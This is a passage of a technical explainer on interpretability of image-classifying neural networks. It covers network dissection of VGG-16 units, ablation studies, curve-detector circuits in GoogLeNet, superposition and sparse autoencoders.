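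They raised the share of activations above the threshold to 1 per cent, and used a second network to label the pixels with 1,825 concepts. Labelling by network let them use any photographs, but the labels were less reliable. The second network's regions for objects had an average IoU of only 23.4 per cent, so some of the mismatch between a unit and a concept may come from the labelling.

Units in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each concept is counted once, though several units often matched the same one, such as "airplane" or "head". No other layer matched as many kinds of object. The number of parts peaked two layers earlier, in conv5_1, where units matched 25 parts, 28 kinds of object, 9 materials and 8 colours.

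The training photographs had scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar" but no object labels, and not all of those scenes contain an airplane. Yet unit 150 in conv5_3 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0 per cent. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which had not been used to train the network. They counted a photograph as an airplane if the unit's highest activation was above 23.4. The balanced accuracy (the average of the share of airplanes accepted and the share of other photographs rejected) was 85.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

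### Removing the ski-resort units

To find out what the units contribute, Bau and colleagues removed some of them by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining the network. For each kind of scene, they ranked the 512 units of conv5_3 by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on the training photographs. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new photographs. For "ski resort", the four most important units had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

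| Units left in conv5_3 | Ski resorts against all other scenes (guessing: 50) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognize ski resorts but hardly affected its overall accuracy. Keeping only those 20 nearly destroyed its overall accuracy but hardly affected its ability to recognize ski resorts. The other classes followed the same pattern. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0 per cent on average. When they removed the other 492, it fell by 3.6 percentage points.

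Removing units gives much stronger evidence than a heat map or a synthetic picture, because it shows what the network depends on. It also suggests part of the algorithm: the network recognizes a ski resort by detecting snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues conclude that the units break the task into simpler ones. They also found that the units that mattered to the most classes were those that best matched a concept.

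But they chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, not by their labels. The experiment shows that each class depends heavily on a few units. The evidence that these units matter because they detect snow or trees is that the labels make sense for a ski resort, and people are good at finding sense in such lists. A stricter test would be to choose units by label and predict what removing them does.

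Bau and colleagues ran this test on a different network, which generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. They could also add doors by switching on 20 door units, though hardly ever in the sky or on a tree. The units' labels predicted these effects, but the test has not been repeated here on a classifier like VGG-16.

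The labelled units also help explain some mistakes. Bau and colleagues made an adversarial example from a photograph of a ski resort, and the network labelled it "bedroom". The snow, mountain, house and tree units had become less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas responded to things that weren't there. Across 1,000 altered photographs, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or to the wrong one.

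### Hits and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that such units should not be called object detectors. A good detector should respond to most examples of its object and to little else. Of the 60 photographs that most strongly activated one unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. But a threshold that admits only those 60 photographs misses 95 per cent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

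Lowering the threshold catches more Monarchs but also lets in more photographs of other things. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from the rest, over 99 per cent of the photographs above it showed something else. The unit is more selective than this figure makes it seem, because fewer than 1 in 500 of the photographs showed a Monarch. Even a threshold that excludes nine tenths of the other photographs lets in dozens of them for every Monarch.

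Gale and colleagues also examined seven units in conv5_3 of a scene-trained VGG-16 that network dissection had labelled "bus". They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses, so a random 100 would contain 0.3 buses on average. Of the 100 photographs that activated the best unit most, 53 showed buses. For the two units that had only just passed the 0.04 cut-off, 12 and 8 did. Even the weakest unit therefore had some connection with buses, but "bus" is a poor description of a unit when most of the photographs that activate it most strongly show other things.

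The test may slightly overcount false alarms, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. If a bus unit responded to a street scene labelled "traffic light", that would count as a false alarm even if the scene contained a bus. Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a question of terminology, and that the units respond to features that occur more often with some objects than others. But they object to a name that suggests the unit has recognized the object. The VGG-16 results support this objection, and it would be safer to say that a unit gives evidence for a bus.

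### Importance to one class or to all

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had questioned whether selective units matter at all. They measured selectivity by comparing a unit's average activation for its strongest class with its average for all other classes:

```
selectivity = (strongest class - other classes)
            ÷ (strongest class + other classes)
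```

The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Gale and colleagues counted three ImageNet classes together as buses. Their best bus unit averaged 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for everything else, which gives a score of (157.6 − 15.2) ÷ (157.6 + 15.2) = 0.82. A unit can therefore score as highly selective even when nearly half of its strongest responses are to other things.

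Morcos and colleagues removed units from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Removing selective units did no more damage to overall performance than removing others. In the 11-layer network it did less damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage there was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or generating images that strongly activate single units, may be misleading.

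They also found that networks which had memorized random labels depended more on single units than networks which had learned patterns that generalize. The networks that generalize seem to spread their information across more units. But the two convolutional networks used batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, and Morcos and colleagues found that it makes units less selective. VGG's original design does not include batch normalization, so selective units may play a larger part in VGG.

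Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. With 365 classes, a 50-point drop in one lowers the average by less than 0.14 points.

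The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage, if only by chance, so the researchers also removed random mixtures of units instead of single ones as a control. The worst-hit classes then lost less accuracy. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing a random set had almost no effect.

These results don't contradict those of Morcos and colleagues. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* also found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, some only to particular ones and some to none. Morcos and colleagues had also measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow or wheels.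 A snow unit helps with several kinds of scene, so it can have low class selectivity and still have a clear meaning. For someone who wants to know how VGG recognizes a ski resort, the effect on that class is more relevant than the effect on overall accuracy.

### Labels that fit only the strongest responses

Network dissection uses only the activations above a threshold and ignores the other 99 per cent or more of a unit's activations, although the rest of the network receives all of them. Gale and colleagues' best bus unit was active for 99 per cent of the buses and also for 49 per cent of the other photographs, usually more weakly. Buses were so rare in the collection that they accounted for only about 3 per cent of the unit's total activation. The label "bus" describes the unit's strongest responses fairly well but doesn't explain the other 97 per cent of its activation.

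The weak responses might come from parts of a bus that also occur elsewhere, such as rows of windows. Or the unit might be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things and the label names only one. In a scene-trained GoogLeNet, Zhou and Bau's team found a unit that responded to both jets and white ellipsoids. This may be why people in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments were much worse at predicting a unit's responses when the photographs were less extreme.

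Checking a label only against the photographs that activate a unit most strongly doesn't show whether the label fits weaker responses or whether everything that fits the label activates the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that most studies with human raters tested labels only this way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applies two simple sanity checks to common measures of label quality, and many fail, including those that use only strongly activating inputs.

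Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of what its label describes, over ImageNet's whole validation set. Having people check every photograph would have cost about $108,000. They cut this to $720 by choosing informative photographs and combining the raters' answers statistically. They tested labels from five methods on 100 units each in ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Labels from the best method had an average correlation of 0.19, and those from the worst three had about 0.12.

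A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because raters made mistakes about 13 per cent of the time, but even the best short labels leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it alone fits labels to the whole range of activations. It can also give a unit several labels with weights, such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat". In an automatic version of the test on ResNet-50, allowing about four labels instead of one raised the correlation for one variant from 0.18 to 0.29, though the longer description is harder to keep in mind.

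### Labels written by other networks

Later methods don't need photographs with labelled pixels. MILAN trains a small network to describe the images that most activate a unit. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) finds a label with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Describe-and-Dissect uses a captioning network to caption the images that most activate a unit and a language model to summarize the captions. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also create and edit images to test hypotheses. Researchers also describe neurons in text models in words, an approach that *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) traces back to this work on vision.

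More elaborate methods have not always produced better labels. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA both scored below the simpler CLIP-Dissect in Oikarinen and colleagues' test. Their labels were sometimes very accurate, but varied more in quality and were often too specific, because both methods focus on the strongest responses.

Several methods try to correct this. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds images that look similar to the strongest ones but barely activate the unit, so that the label has to capture the difference. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes a label and then checks whether the concept it names activates the unit. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model receives captions of image patches together with activation scores from 0 to 10, including low ones. In one example, a patch of grass scored 5 and a patch of cloudy sky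 scored 6, which shows how hard it can be to find one word for such different patches.

In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) label a unit by searching for concepts that activate it strongly. The search starts with ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model sees the classes and their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then makes five pictures of that concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also tries to summarize the three highest-scoring concepts. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". Zaigrajew and colleagues call the method "gray-box" in the access sense, because it uses the unit's activations but not the network's weights or gradients.

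In ResNets and vision transformers, pictures of LINE's label for a unit activated that unit more than comparison pictures did 95 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. About a quarter of the labels LINE chose were not in its starting vocabulary. But across ordinary photographs, the average correlation between a unit's activation and how well the photograph fitted the label was only 0.047. That was the highest average of the four methods compared, and Zaigrajew and colleagues take it as evidence that their labels fit the full range of activations, but it is too low to support that. It isn't comparable with the 0.19 above, because the two studies calculated the fit differently. LINE's labels describe the strongest responses best, as expected of a method that searches for whatever activates a unit most.

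Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by removing the object from the photograph instead of the unit from the network. When an image-editing model removed a volcano or a steam train and left the rest of the scene, the matching unit's activation fell almost to zero. This is direct evidence that the object caused the response in that photograph. The editing model sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves traces of its own, in which case it is unclear whether the label or the edit is wrong.

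## Reading a computation from the weights

The weights contain the calculation a network uses to detect snow. Labeling a unit "snow" only describes what it responds to, and removing the unit only shows what depends on it. Once researchers know what two connected units detect, they can begin to interpret the weight between them. For example, a positive weight from a wheel unit to a car unit means that wheels count as evidence for a car.

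From 2018, a team at the AI company OpenAI studied GoogLeNet, which they called InceptionV1, in this way. They used feature visualizations to refer to its units. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) compares these pictures to the variable names in a computer program.

### Three claims about networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, based this work on three claims:

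1. Networks consist of features that people can understand, such as curves or floppy ears. Each feature corresponds to a weighted combination of a layer's units, and often to a single unit.
2. Weights connect these features into *circuits*, groups of units that together carry out an identifiable computation. People can understand circuits too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even if people train them for different tasks.

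They called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims became part of modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

The claim that the same features and circuits recur in different networks had the least evidence. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors from AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet. It also shows units from all four that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The evidence from VGG-19 is limited to these few examples. *Zoom In* calls its evidence "anecdotal", and that evidence concerns only features. Showing that circuits recur would require finding the same pattern of weights between the same features in several networks.

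*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) measured how well single units in the first five layers of VGG-16 can tell an edge at a particular angle from random noise. No unit in the second layer did this well. From the third layer on, each angle usually had at least one unit that was right at least 90 per cent of the time, though the best unit for 45-degree edges reached only 87 per cent. Only 18 per cent of all the units reached 75 per cent, when guessing would score 50. These scores are upper limits, because the researchers chose each unit's threshold using the test images. VGG-16 therefore has some good edge detectors, but most of its early units are not clean edge detectors.

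### Ten units that detect curves

The most thorough study of a group of hidden units is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which argues that ten units in GoogLeNet's layer 3b each detect curves at a particular angle. The team chose curves because they are only a little more complex than edges, are easy to draw, and appear early enough in the network that researchers could trace every connection back to the pixels.

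Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when its objective rewarded variety. Earlier experiments with GoogLeNet had shown that such pictures reveal little about a unit's weaker responses, so Cammarata and colleagues looked at photographs across the whole range of activations for unit 379. The unit was active for 11 per cent of the photographs. It responded most strongly to curves like the one in the synthetic picture, and more weakly to curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. The weighted sum before the rectifier was most negative for curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

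Many of the photographs that most strongly activated the unit showed clocks, so the unit might have been detecting clocks. To check this, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gives its exact contribution to the unit's sum. They then made pictures of what the contributing units had detected, and the pictures showed the curved rim.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He used four groups: curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. The groups matched the activations well. Some images that he had put in other groups still activated the unit, and many of those turned out to contain a faint curve. (After looking at hundreds of curves he had begun to see afterimages, and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real.)

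Strong activations are rare, but they may still matter to the rest of the network because they can make up much of a unit's total activation. If a unit outputs 10 for each of 100 images and 200 for each of 10 others, the 10 strong responses contribute 2,000 of the total of 3,000. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of unit 379's total activation, while buses accounted for about 3 per cent of the total for Gale and colleagues' best bus unit. "Curve" is therefore a much better description of unit 379 than "bus" was of their unit. It is unclear how much of the other 45 per cent of unit 379's activation came from curves that Cammarata missed.

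The researchers then drew their own curves so they could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings activated the unit more than almost any photograph, at up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. As they rotated an image, one unit's response faded while the next unit's rose. Together, the ten units cover nearly all angles, and other units that respond to curves at two different angles help fill the gaps.

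These experiments also showed that changes in angle or curvature that a person would barely notice could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations. Even here, the label describes only approximately what the unit does.

Cammarata and colleagues found that in many networks, including ones trained on scenes, curve units respond a little more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the spokes of a wheel. They don't know why. This detail is better evidence that features recur across networks than the curves themselves, because nobody was looking for it.

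### How earlier units build a curve

The curve units in layer 3b get most of their input from line units and smaller curve units in earlier layers, in some cases through 5 by 5 filters. Here is a simplified filter for a unit that detects an arch, the top part of a circle. A dot stands for a weight near zero, and a "bowl" is an upside-down arch.

```
 from small arches     from small bowls      from small ")" curves
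 to the arch unit      to the arch unit      to the ")" unit

  .  .  .  .  .         .  .  .  .  .         .  +  +  .  .
  .  +  +  +  .         .  -  -  -  .         .  .  .  +  .
  +  .  .  .  +         -  .  .  .  -         .  .  .  +  .
  +  .  .  .  +         -  .  .  .  -         .  .  .  +  .
  .  .  .  .  .         .  .  .  .  .         .  +  +  .  .
```

The positive weights in the left grid form an arch, so the unit adds up evidence of small curves at each point along a larger one. If every plus is a weight of 1 and the small-arch unit has an activation of 3 at all seven positions, it adds 21 to the sum. If the small-bowl unit has those activations instead, it subtracts 21, and the rectifier turns the negative total into zero. Line units that run along the arch also add to the sum.

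The right grid shows the weights for a curve turned by 90 degrees. It is the left grid turned by 90 degrees, and its input comes from small curves turned by the same amount. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found this symmetry in many parts of GoogLeNet. The symmetry makes the weights much easier to understand, since anyone who understands one of the ten curve units largely understands the other nine. Some families of units repeat sooner, such as line units, which repeat after 180 degrees because a line turned that far looks the same. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common, and mirror images, such as units for dogs' snouts that point left or right, become more common.

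Rotation also recurs in the weights of other units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes the family of units that compare fine detail with coarse detail. Each unit responds most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together they cover the full circle. Their weights are positive for fine detail on one side and for coarse detail on the other, and this arrangement rotates from one unit to the next.

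### Writing the curve detectors by hand

If the researchers understood the algorithm, they should have been able to write it themselves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small Python program they wrote to fill in new weights, rather than copy GoogLeNet's, according to their account of how the network combines lines into curves. According to Olah, the program set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. The handwritten units responded to drawn curves roughly as the trained units did, across a range of sizes and angles.

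They also replaced GoogLeNet's trained units with the handwritten ones. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems by Neel Nanda, gives the circuit's size as about 50,000 parameters and reports that the replacement "(mostly)" recovered the network's original performance. The handwritten version handled variations in colour and texture less well.

This is stronger evidence than showing that a label fits a unit or that removing the unit harms performance, because it tests an account of the steps in between. It shows that lines and small curves, combined this way, are enough to do most of what the curve units do, but not that GoogLeNet does nothing else. *Zoom In* notes that many smaller weights lead into the curve units and that the researchers don't know what they do. Those weights might explain part of the difference in performance.

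### Dogs' heads and cars

*Zoom In* also describes circuits for whole objects. One spans four layers and detects dogs' heads. It has separate units for heads that face left and heads that face right, and each side inhibits the other before a later unit combines them. With made-up weights, the last steps look like this:

```
left  = max(0, L - R)
right = max(0, R - L)
head  = left + right
```

L is the evidence for a head facing left, and R is the evidence for a head facing right. If L is 5 and R is 1, then left is 4, right is 0 and head is 4. If both L and R are 5, head is 0. The circuit is therefore somewhat like the earlier three-unit network, which responds if exactly one of its two inputs is on.

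One unit in GoogLeNet responds to a head joined to a neck only if the head is on the correct side. A simpler method would be to count eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur. Olah reports that removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. This result tests the circuit, because the researchers' reading of the weights predicts it. But Brendel and Bethge found that parts of an image more than about 30 pixels apart hardly affected each other in VGG-16, so that network may have no counterpart to GoogLeNet's circuit for checking how parts are arranged.

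In another circuit, a unit detects cars by adding evidence of windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. The weights are easy to follow up to this point, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, an example of superposition.

### How much of the network this explains

In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's roughly 10,000 units "quite well". In the early layers, they understood about 80 per cent. These figures depend on what the researchers counted as understanding, and few of the units had been tested nearly as thoroughly as the curve detectors. Olah also wrote that nobody completely understood any non-trivial neural network.

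The detailed work is slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. They say it takes much less time to learn roughly what a unit does, and that they had understood the basics of the curve units at first glance. This is probably true of curves, but it is less reassuring for units deeper in the network. First impressions of the dog-fur unit, for example, were wrong.

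Later layers are harder to read. Researchers can draw a thousand curves with a short program, but they need a three-dimensional model to vary the angle of a dog's head. Later units are also harder to describe in words. One unit in layer 4a seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had unexplained responses at two other angles. Photographs then showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. *Curve Detectors* describes the choice between calling it a curve detector or a cup detector as a matter of judgement. Finally, many later units are polysemantic, so a weight from one of them has no single meaning.

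### Doubts about circuits

One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, thought the success of ResNets counted against the claims in *Zoom In*. In a ResNet, connections carry the data past each group of layers, and the layers only add a correction to it. The commenter thought a very deep network of this kind might gradually "massage" its data into shape, without any readable steps such as combining wheels and windows to detect a car.

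This doubt applies less to VGG, which has no such connections and far fewer layers than the deepest ResNets. Later work also suggests that a network can skip layers and still compute in readable steps. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) looks at how a small ResNet comes to respond to the same thing at different sizes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a circuit much like GoogLeNet's in a vision transformer, which, like a ResNet, adds corrections as it goes. Line features combine into a curve feature, and line and curve features then combine into one for the upper half of a curved shape. This is better evidence that circuits recur than *Zoom In* had, because it compares the steps as well as the features. But it covers only a simple computation, and a network could build curves in readable steps and still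 do something less orderly with them later.

Another worry on the forum was that researchers might explain 95 per cent of a network and miss something important in the rest. One reply proposed rebuilding only the part that people understand and measuring how much worse the rebuilt network performs. The experiment with handwritten curve units is a small version of this test. Nobody has done it for a whole network like GoogLeNet or VGG.

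A further comment compared networks to Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Anyone can work out what a single square will do next, but predicting the whole grid a million steps later can be very hard. The reply was that a network is trained on photographs of regular things such as trees and cars, so its weights probably reflect some of that regularity. This is plausible for the circuits found so far, but it doesn't guarantee that many small explanations will add up to an explanation of why VGG gave an image one label rather than another.

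Other critics object that researchers publish the neatest-looking circuits. Olah and colleagues state in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that they chose the four units in the curve circuit diagram for their clean weights and even spacing. That is reasonable for a diagram, but readers can't infer from it how clean a typical circuit is.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt the value of reverse-engineering networks from their units and circuits. They note that Google DeepMind said in March 2025 that it was giving this work lower priority. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more of it and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. By then the argument was mostly about language models, on which researchers now do most of their circuit tracing.

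### Finding circuits automatically

A program can do part of the work by removing weights instead of interpreting them. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) is based on the idea that each feature depends mainly on a sparse set of paths through the network. The method scores the weights by their importance to a chosen feature and removes the least important ones, while trying to keep the feature's activations nearly the same. The remaining weights are a candidate for the feature's circuit.

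Andrade (2025) applied this approach to whole classes in AlexNet. The program uses gradients to estimate how much each weight contributes to a class score, much as heat maps do for pixels, and averages the estimates over several photographs. Four photographs per class were enough for a stable ranking of the weights. The program then sets weights to zero, lowest-ranked first, until the remaining circuit no longer approximates the full network well enough.

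*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the typical class circuit in AlexNet needed only 5 per cent of the connections to keep 85 per cent of its original score. With about 13 per cent of the connections, the typical circuit scored nearly twice as high as the full network. The proposed explanation is that the full network has to balance competing classes, and pruning removes some of the inhibition between them. If so, the pruned circuit does not accurately show how the network reaches its answer, because it leaves out some of that inhibition. A high score shows that the remaining connections are enough to recognize the class, but the full network may use them differently.

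The circuits for different classes shared from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent of their connections, so some classes have almost separate routes through AlexNet while others use nearly the same one. The same method should work on VGG, which has a similar design, but 5 per cent of VGG-16's parameters would still be almost 7 million numbers. Pruning leaves less to read, but a person or another program must still find out what the remaining units detect.

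### Curves again, in 2026

Researchers have returned to GoogLeNet's curve units with newer tools, including the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that these items fill most of the gaps between the angles that single units cover. Each item still covers only a narrow range of angles, so a single property, the direction of a curve, is split across many items.

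*Structuring Sparsity* therefore groups the items into blocks, and a single block covered every angle. This is possible because a few numbers can describe a direction continuously. For example, the pair cos θ and sin θ is different for every angle θ in a full circle. The method also found patterns that repeat two or three times per turn. A pattern such as cos 2θ has the same value at 30 and 210 degrees, so it records the angle of a line but not which way a curve faces. This could explain the families of units that repeat after 180 degrees, which Olah and colleagues had noticed but not derived from anything more basic.

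The ten curve units still respond as Cammarata and colleagues described, but on this account they are samples from one continuous feature. How simple a circuit looks depends on what we count as a feature, and single units are not always the best choice.

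## Units that respond to several unrelated things

One unit in GoogLeNet's layer 4e responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* concludes that the unit is polysemantic, rather than responding to something subtle that these share, such as pairs of round shapes that could be eyes or headlights. Feature visualization of the unit produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

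A unit that responds to several unrelated things causes problems for any method that examines a network one unit at a time. A label describes only part of the unit's behaviour, and if it responds to both cats and cars, removing it could damage the recognition of both. Its weights are also ambiguous, because if two connected units have five meanings each, the same weights must cover 25 possible pairs of meanings.

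GoogLeNet can separate cars from animals because its car circuit has a unit for cars alone before the car feature spreads over dog units. Olah and colleagues think this spreading saves units. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

### Three features in two units

A small example shows how a network can store more features than it has units. Suppose that two units have to represent cats, cars and boats. Each feature gets a *direction*, which is a fixed pattern of activations across the two units, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

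```
         unit 1   unit 2
cat       1.00     0.00
car      -0.50     0.87
boat     -0.50    -0.87
```

Neither unit has a single meaning. Unit 1 outputs −0.5 for a car and also for a boat, while unit 2 is positive for a car and negative for a boat. To recover a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies the rectifier. For a cat alone, this gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the others, which the rectifier turns into 0. The method only goes wrong when features occur together:

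```
present        unit 1   unit 2      cat   car   boat
cat             1.00     0.00       1     0     0
car            -0.50     0.87       0     1     0
cat and car     0.50     0.87       0.5   0.5   0
all three       0.00     0.00       0     0     0
```

The alternative is to give cats and cars a unit each and ignore boats. If each feature appears independently in 1 per cent of pictures, ignoring boats gives an average squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.00015 for the overlapping directions. If each appears in half of the pictures, ignoring boats is better, with an error of 0.5 compared with 0.56.

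Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that training leads to similar arrangements. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer units and then recover the list. With two units and five features of unequal importance, a network kept only the two most important when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without a rectifier never stored more features than they had units.

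Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. But VGG's units can't output negative numbers after the rectifier, so its features can't be 120 degrees apart. They would have to overlap in ways that add small false signals, which the next layer can remove with a negative bias.

Superposition is harder to demonstrate in a real network, because nobody has a list of the network's true features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives one clear case, in which ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 activations. VGG-16 has no such shortage at that stage, because it computes the scores from 4,096 units. But at each position of conv5_3, it has only 512 units for everything it might need to represent.

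In the tiny networks, features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension. This fits a unit that responds to cats and cars better than one that responds to cats' faces and cats' legs. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that some researchers instead argue that polysemantic units arise by accident, through noise or through regularization (extra constraints on training). A polysemantic unit therefore does not prove that the network needed the space.

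### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers can try to recover those directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps, an encoder and a decoder. Here x is the list of activations at one position of an image:

```
encoder:  strength of item i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)
decoder:  rewritten x        = c + sum of (strength of item i × d_i)
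loss:     sum of (x - rewritten x)² + λ × sum of strengths
```

Gradient descent adjusts e, b, c and d, while the original network stays fixed. Each d is a direction, and the list of directions is usually several times longer than the list of units. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second part penalizes large strengths, and λ sets how much this matters. (The directions also need a fixed length, or some equivalent adjustment, because otherwise training could evade the penalty with long directions and tiny strengths.)

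The penalty makes the result readable. In the example above, the activations (1, 0) equal 1 × cat. They also equal 2 × cat + 1 × car + 1 × boat, because the three directions sum to zero. Both versions are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the loss is lower for the first.

The penalty also shrinks the strengths. If only one feature is present, with a true strength of s, and λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a strength of s − 0.05. A strength of 1 becomes 0.95, and any strength below 0.05 becomes 0. A *top-k* autoencoder avoids this by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the others to zero, with no penalty. But it keeps the same number of features for a patch of clear sky as for a crowded street. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds penalties to a top-k autoencoder.

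The resulting directions have no names, so researchers interpret each one as they would a unit, with photographs and synthetic pictures. They also check how well the list reproduces the original activations. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder that rewrites 768 activations using 8,192 items and accounts for 99.8 per cent of their variation. This shows that little information was lost, but not that a person can interpret the items. *Beyond the Hard Budget* therefore uses a Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar an item's most strongly activating images are to each other. Like many tests of single units, the score leaves out weaker responses.

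### The missing curve detectors

Soon after researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in language models, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to five early layers of GoogLeNet. Gorton found curve features that closely matched the ten known curve units in layer 3b, and others that filled several of the gaps between those units' angles. Gorton tested the features with drawn curves at known angles, as Cammarata and colleagues had done for the units, so the evidence doesn't rest only on how the photographs look.

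The autoencoder also separated some units into simpler parts. One unit in layer 3b responded to boundaries, most strongly when there was fur on one side. The autoencoder's list had separate items for boundaries in general and boundaries with fur. Earlier researchers could not categorize one unit in the second convolutional layer. The autoencoder split it into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and more complex patterns.

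One unit responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend partly on the penalty.

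Gorton calls the work a very early report and does not try to show systematically that the examples are typical. The work also missed some features. GoogLeNet divides layer 3b into parallel branches with different filter sizes. Gorton expected each feature to stay within one branch, and trained the autoencoder only on the branch with 5 by 5 filters. A later autoencoder for the whole layer showed that even the feature most concentrated in that branch had about a fifth of its weight elsewhere. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also gives examples of features spread over more than one layer.

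### Whether people find the features clearer

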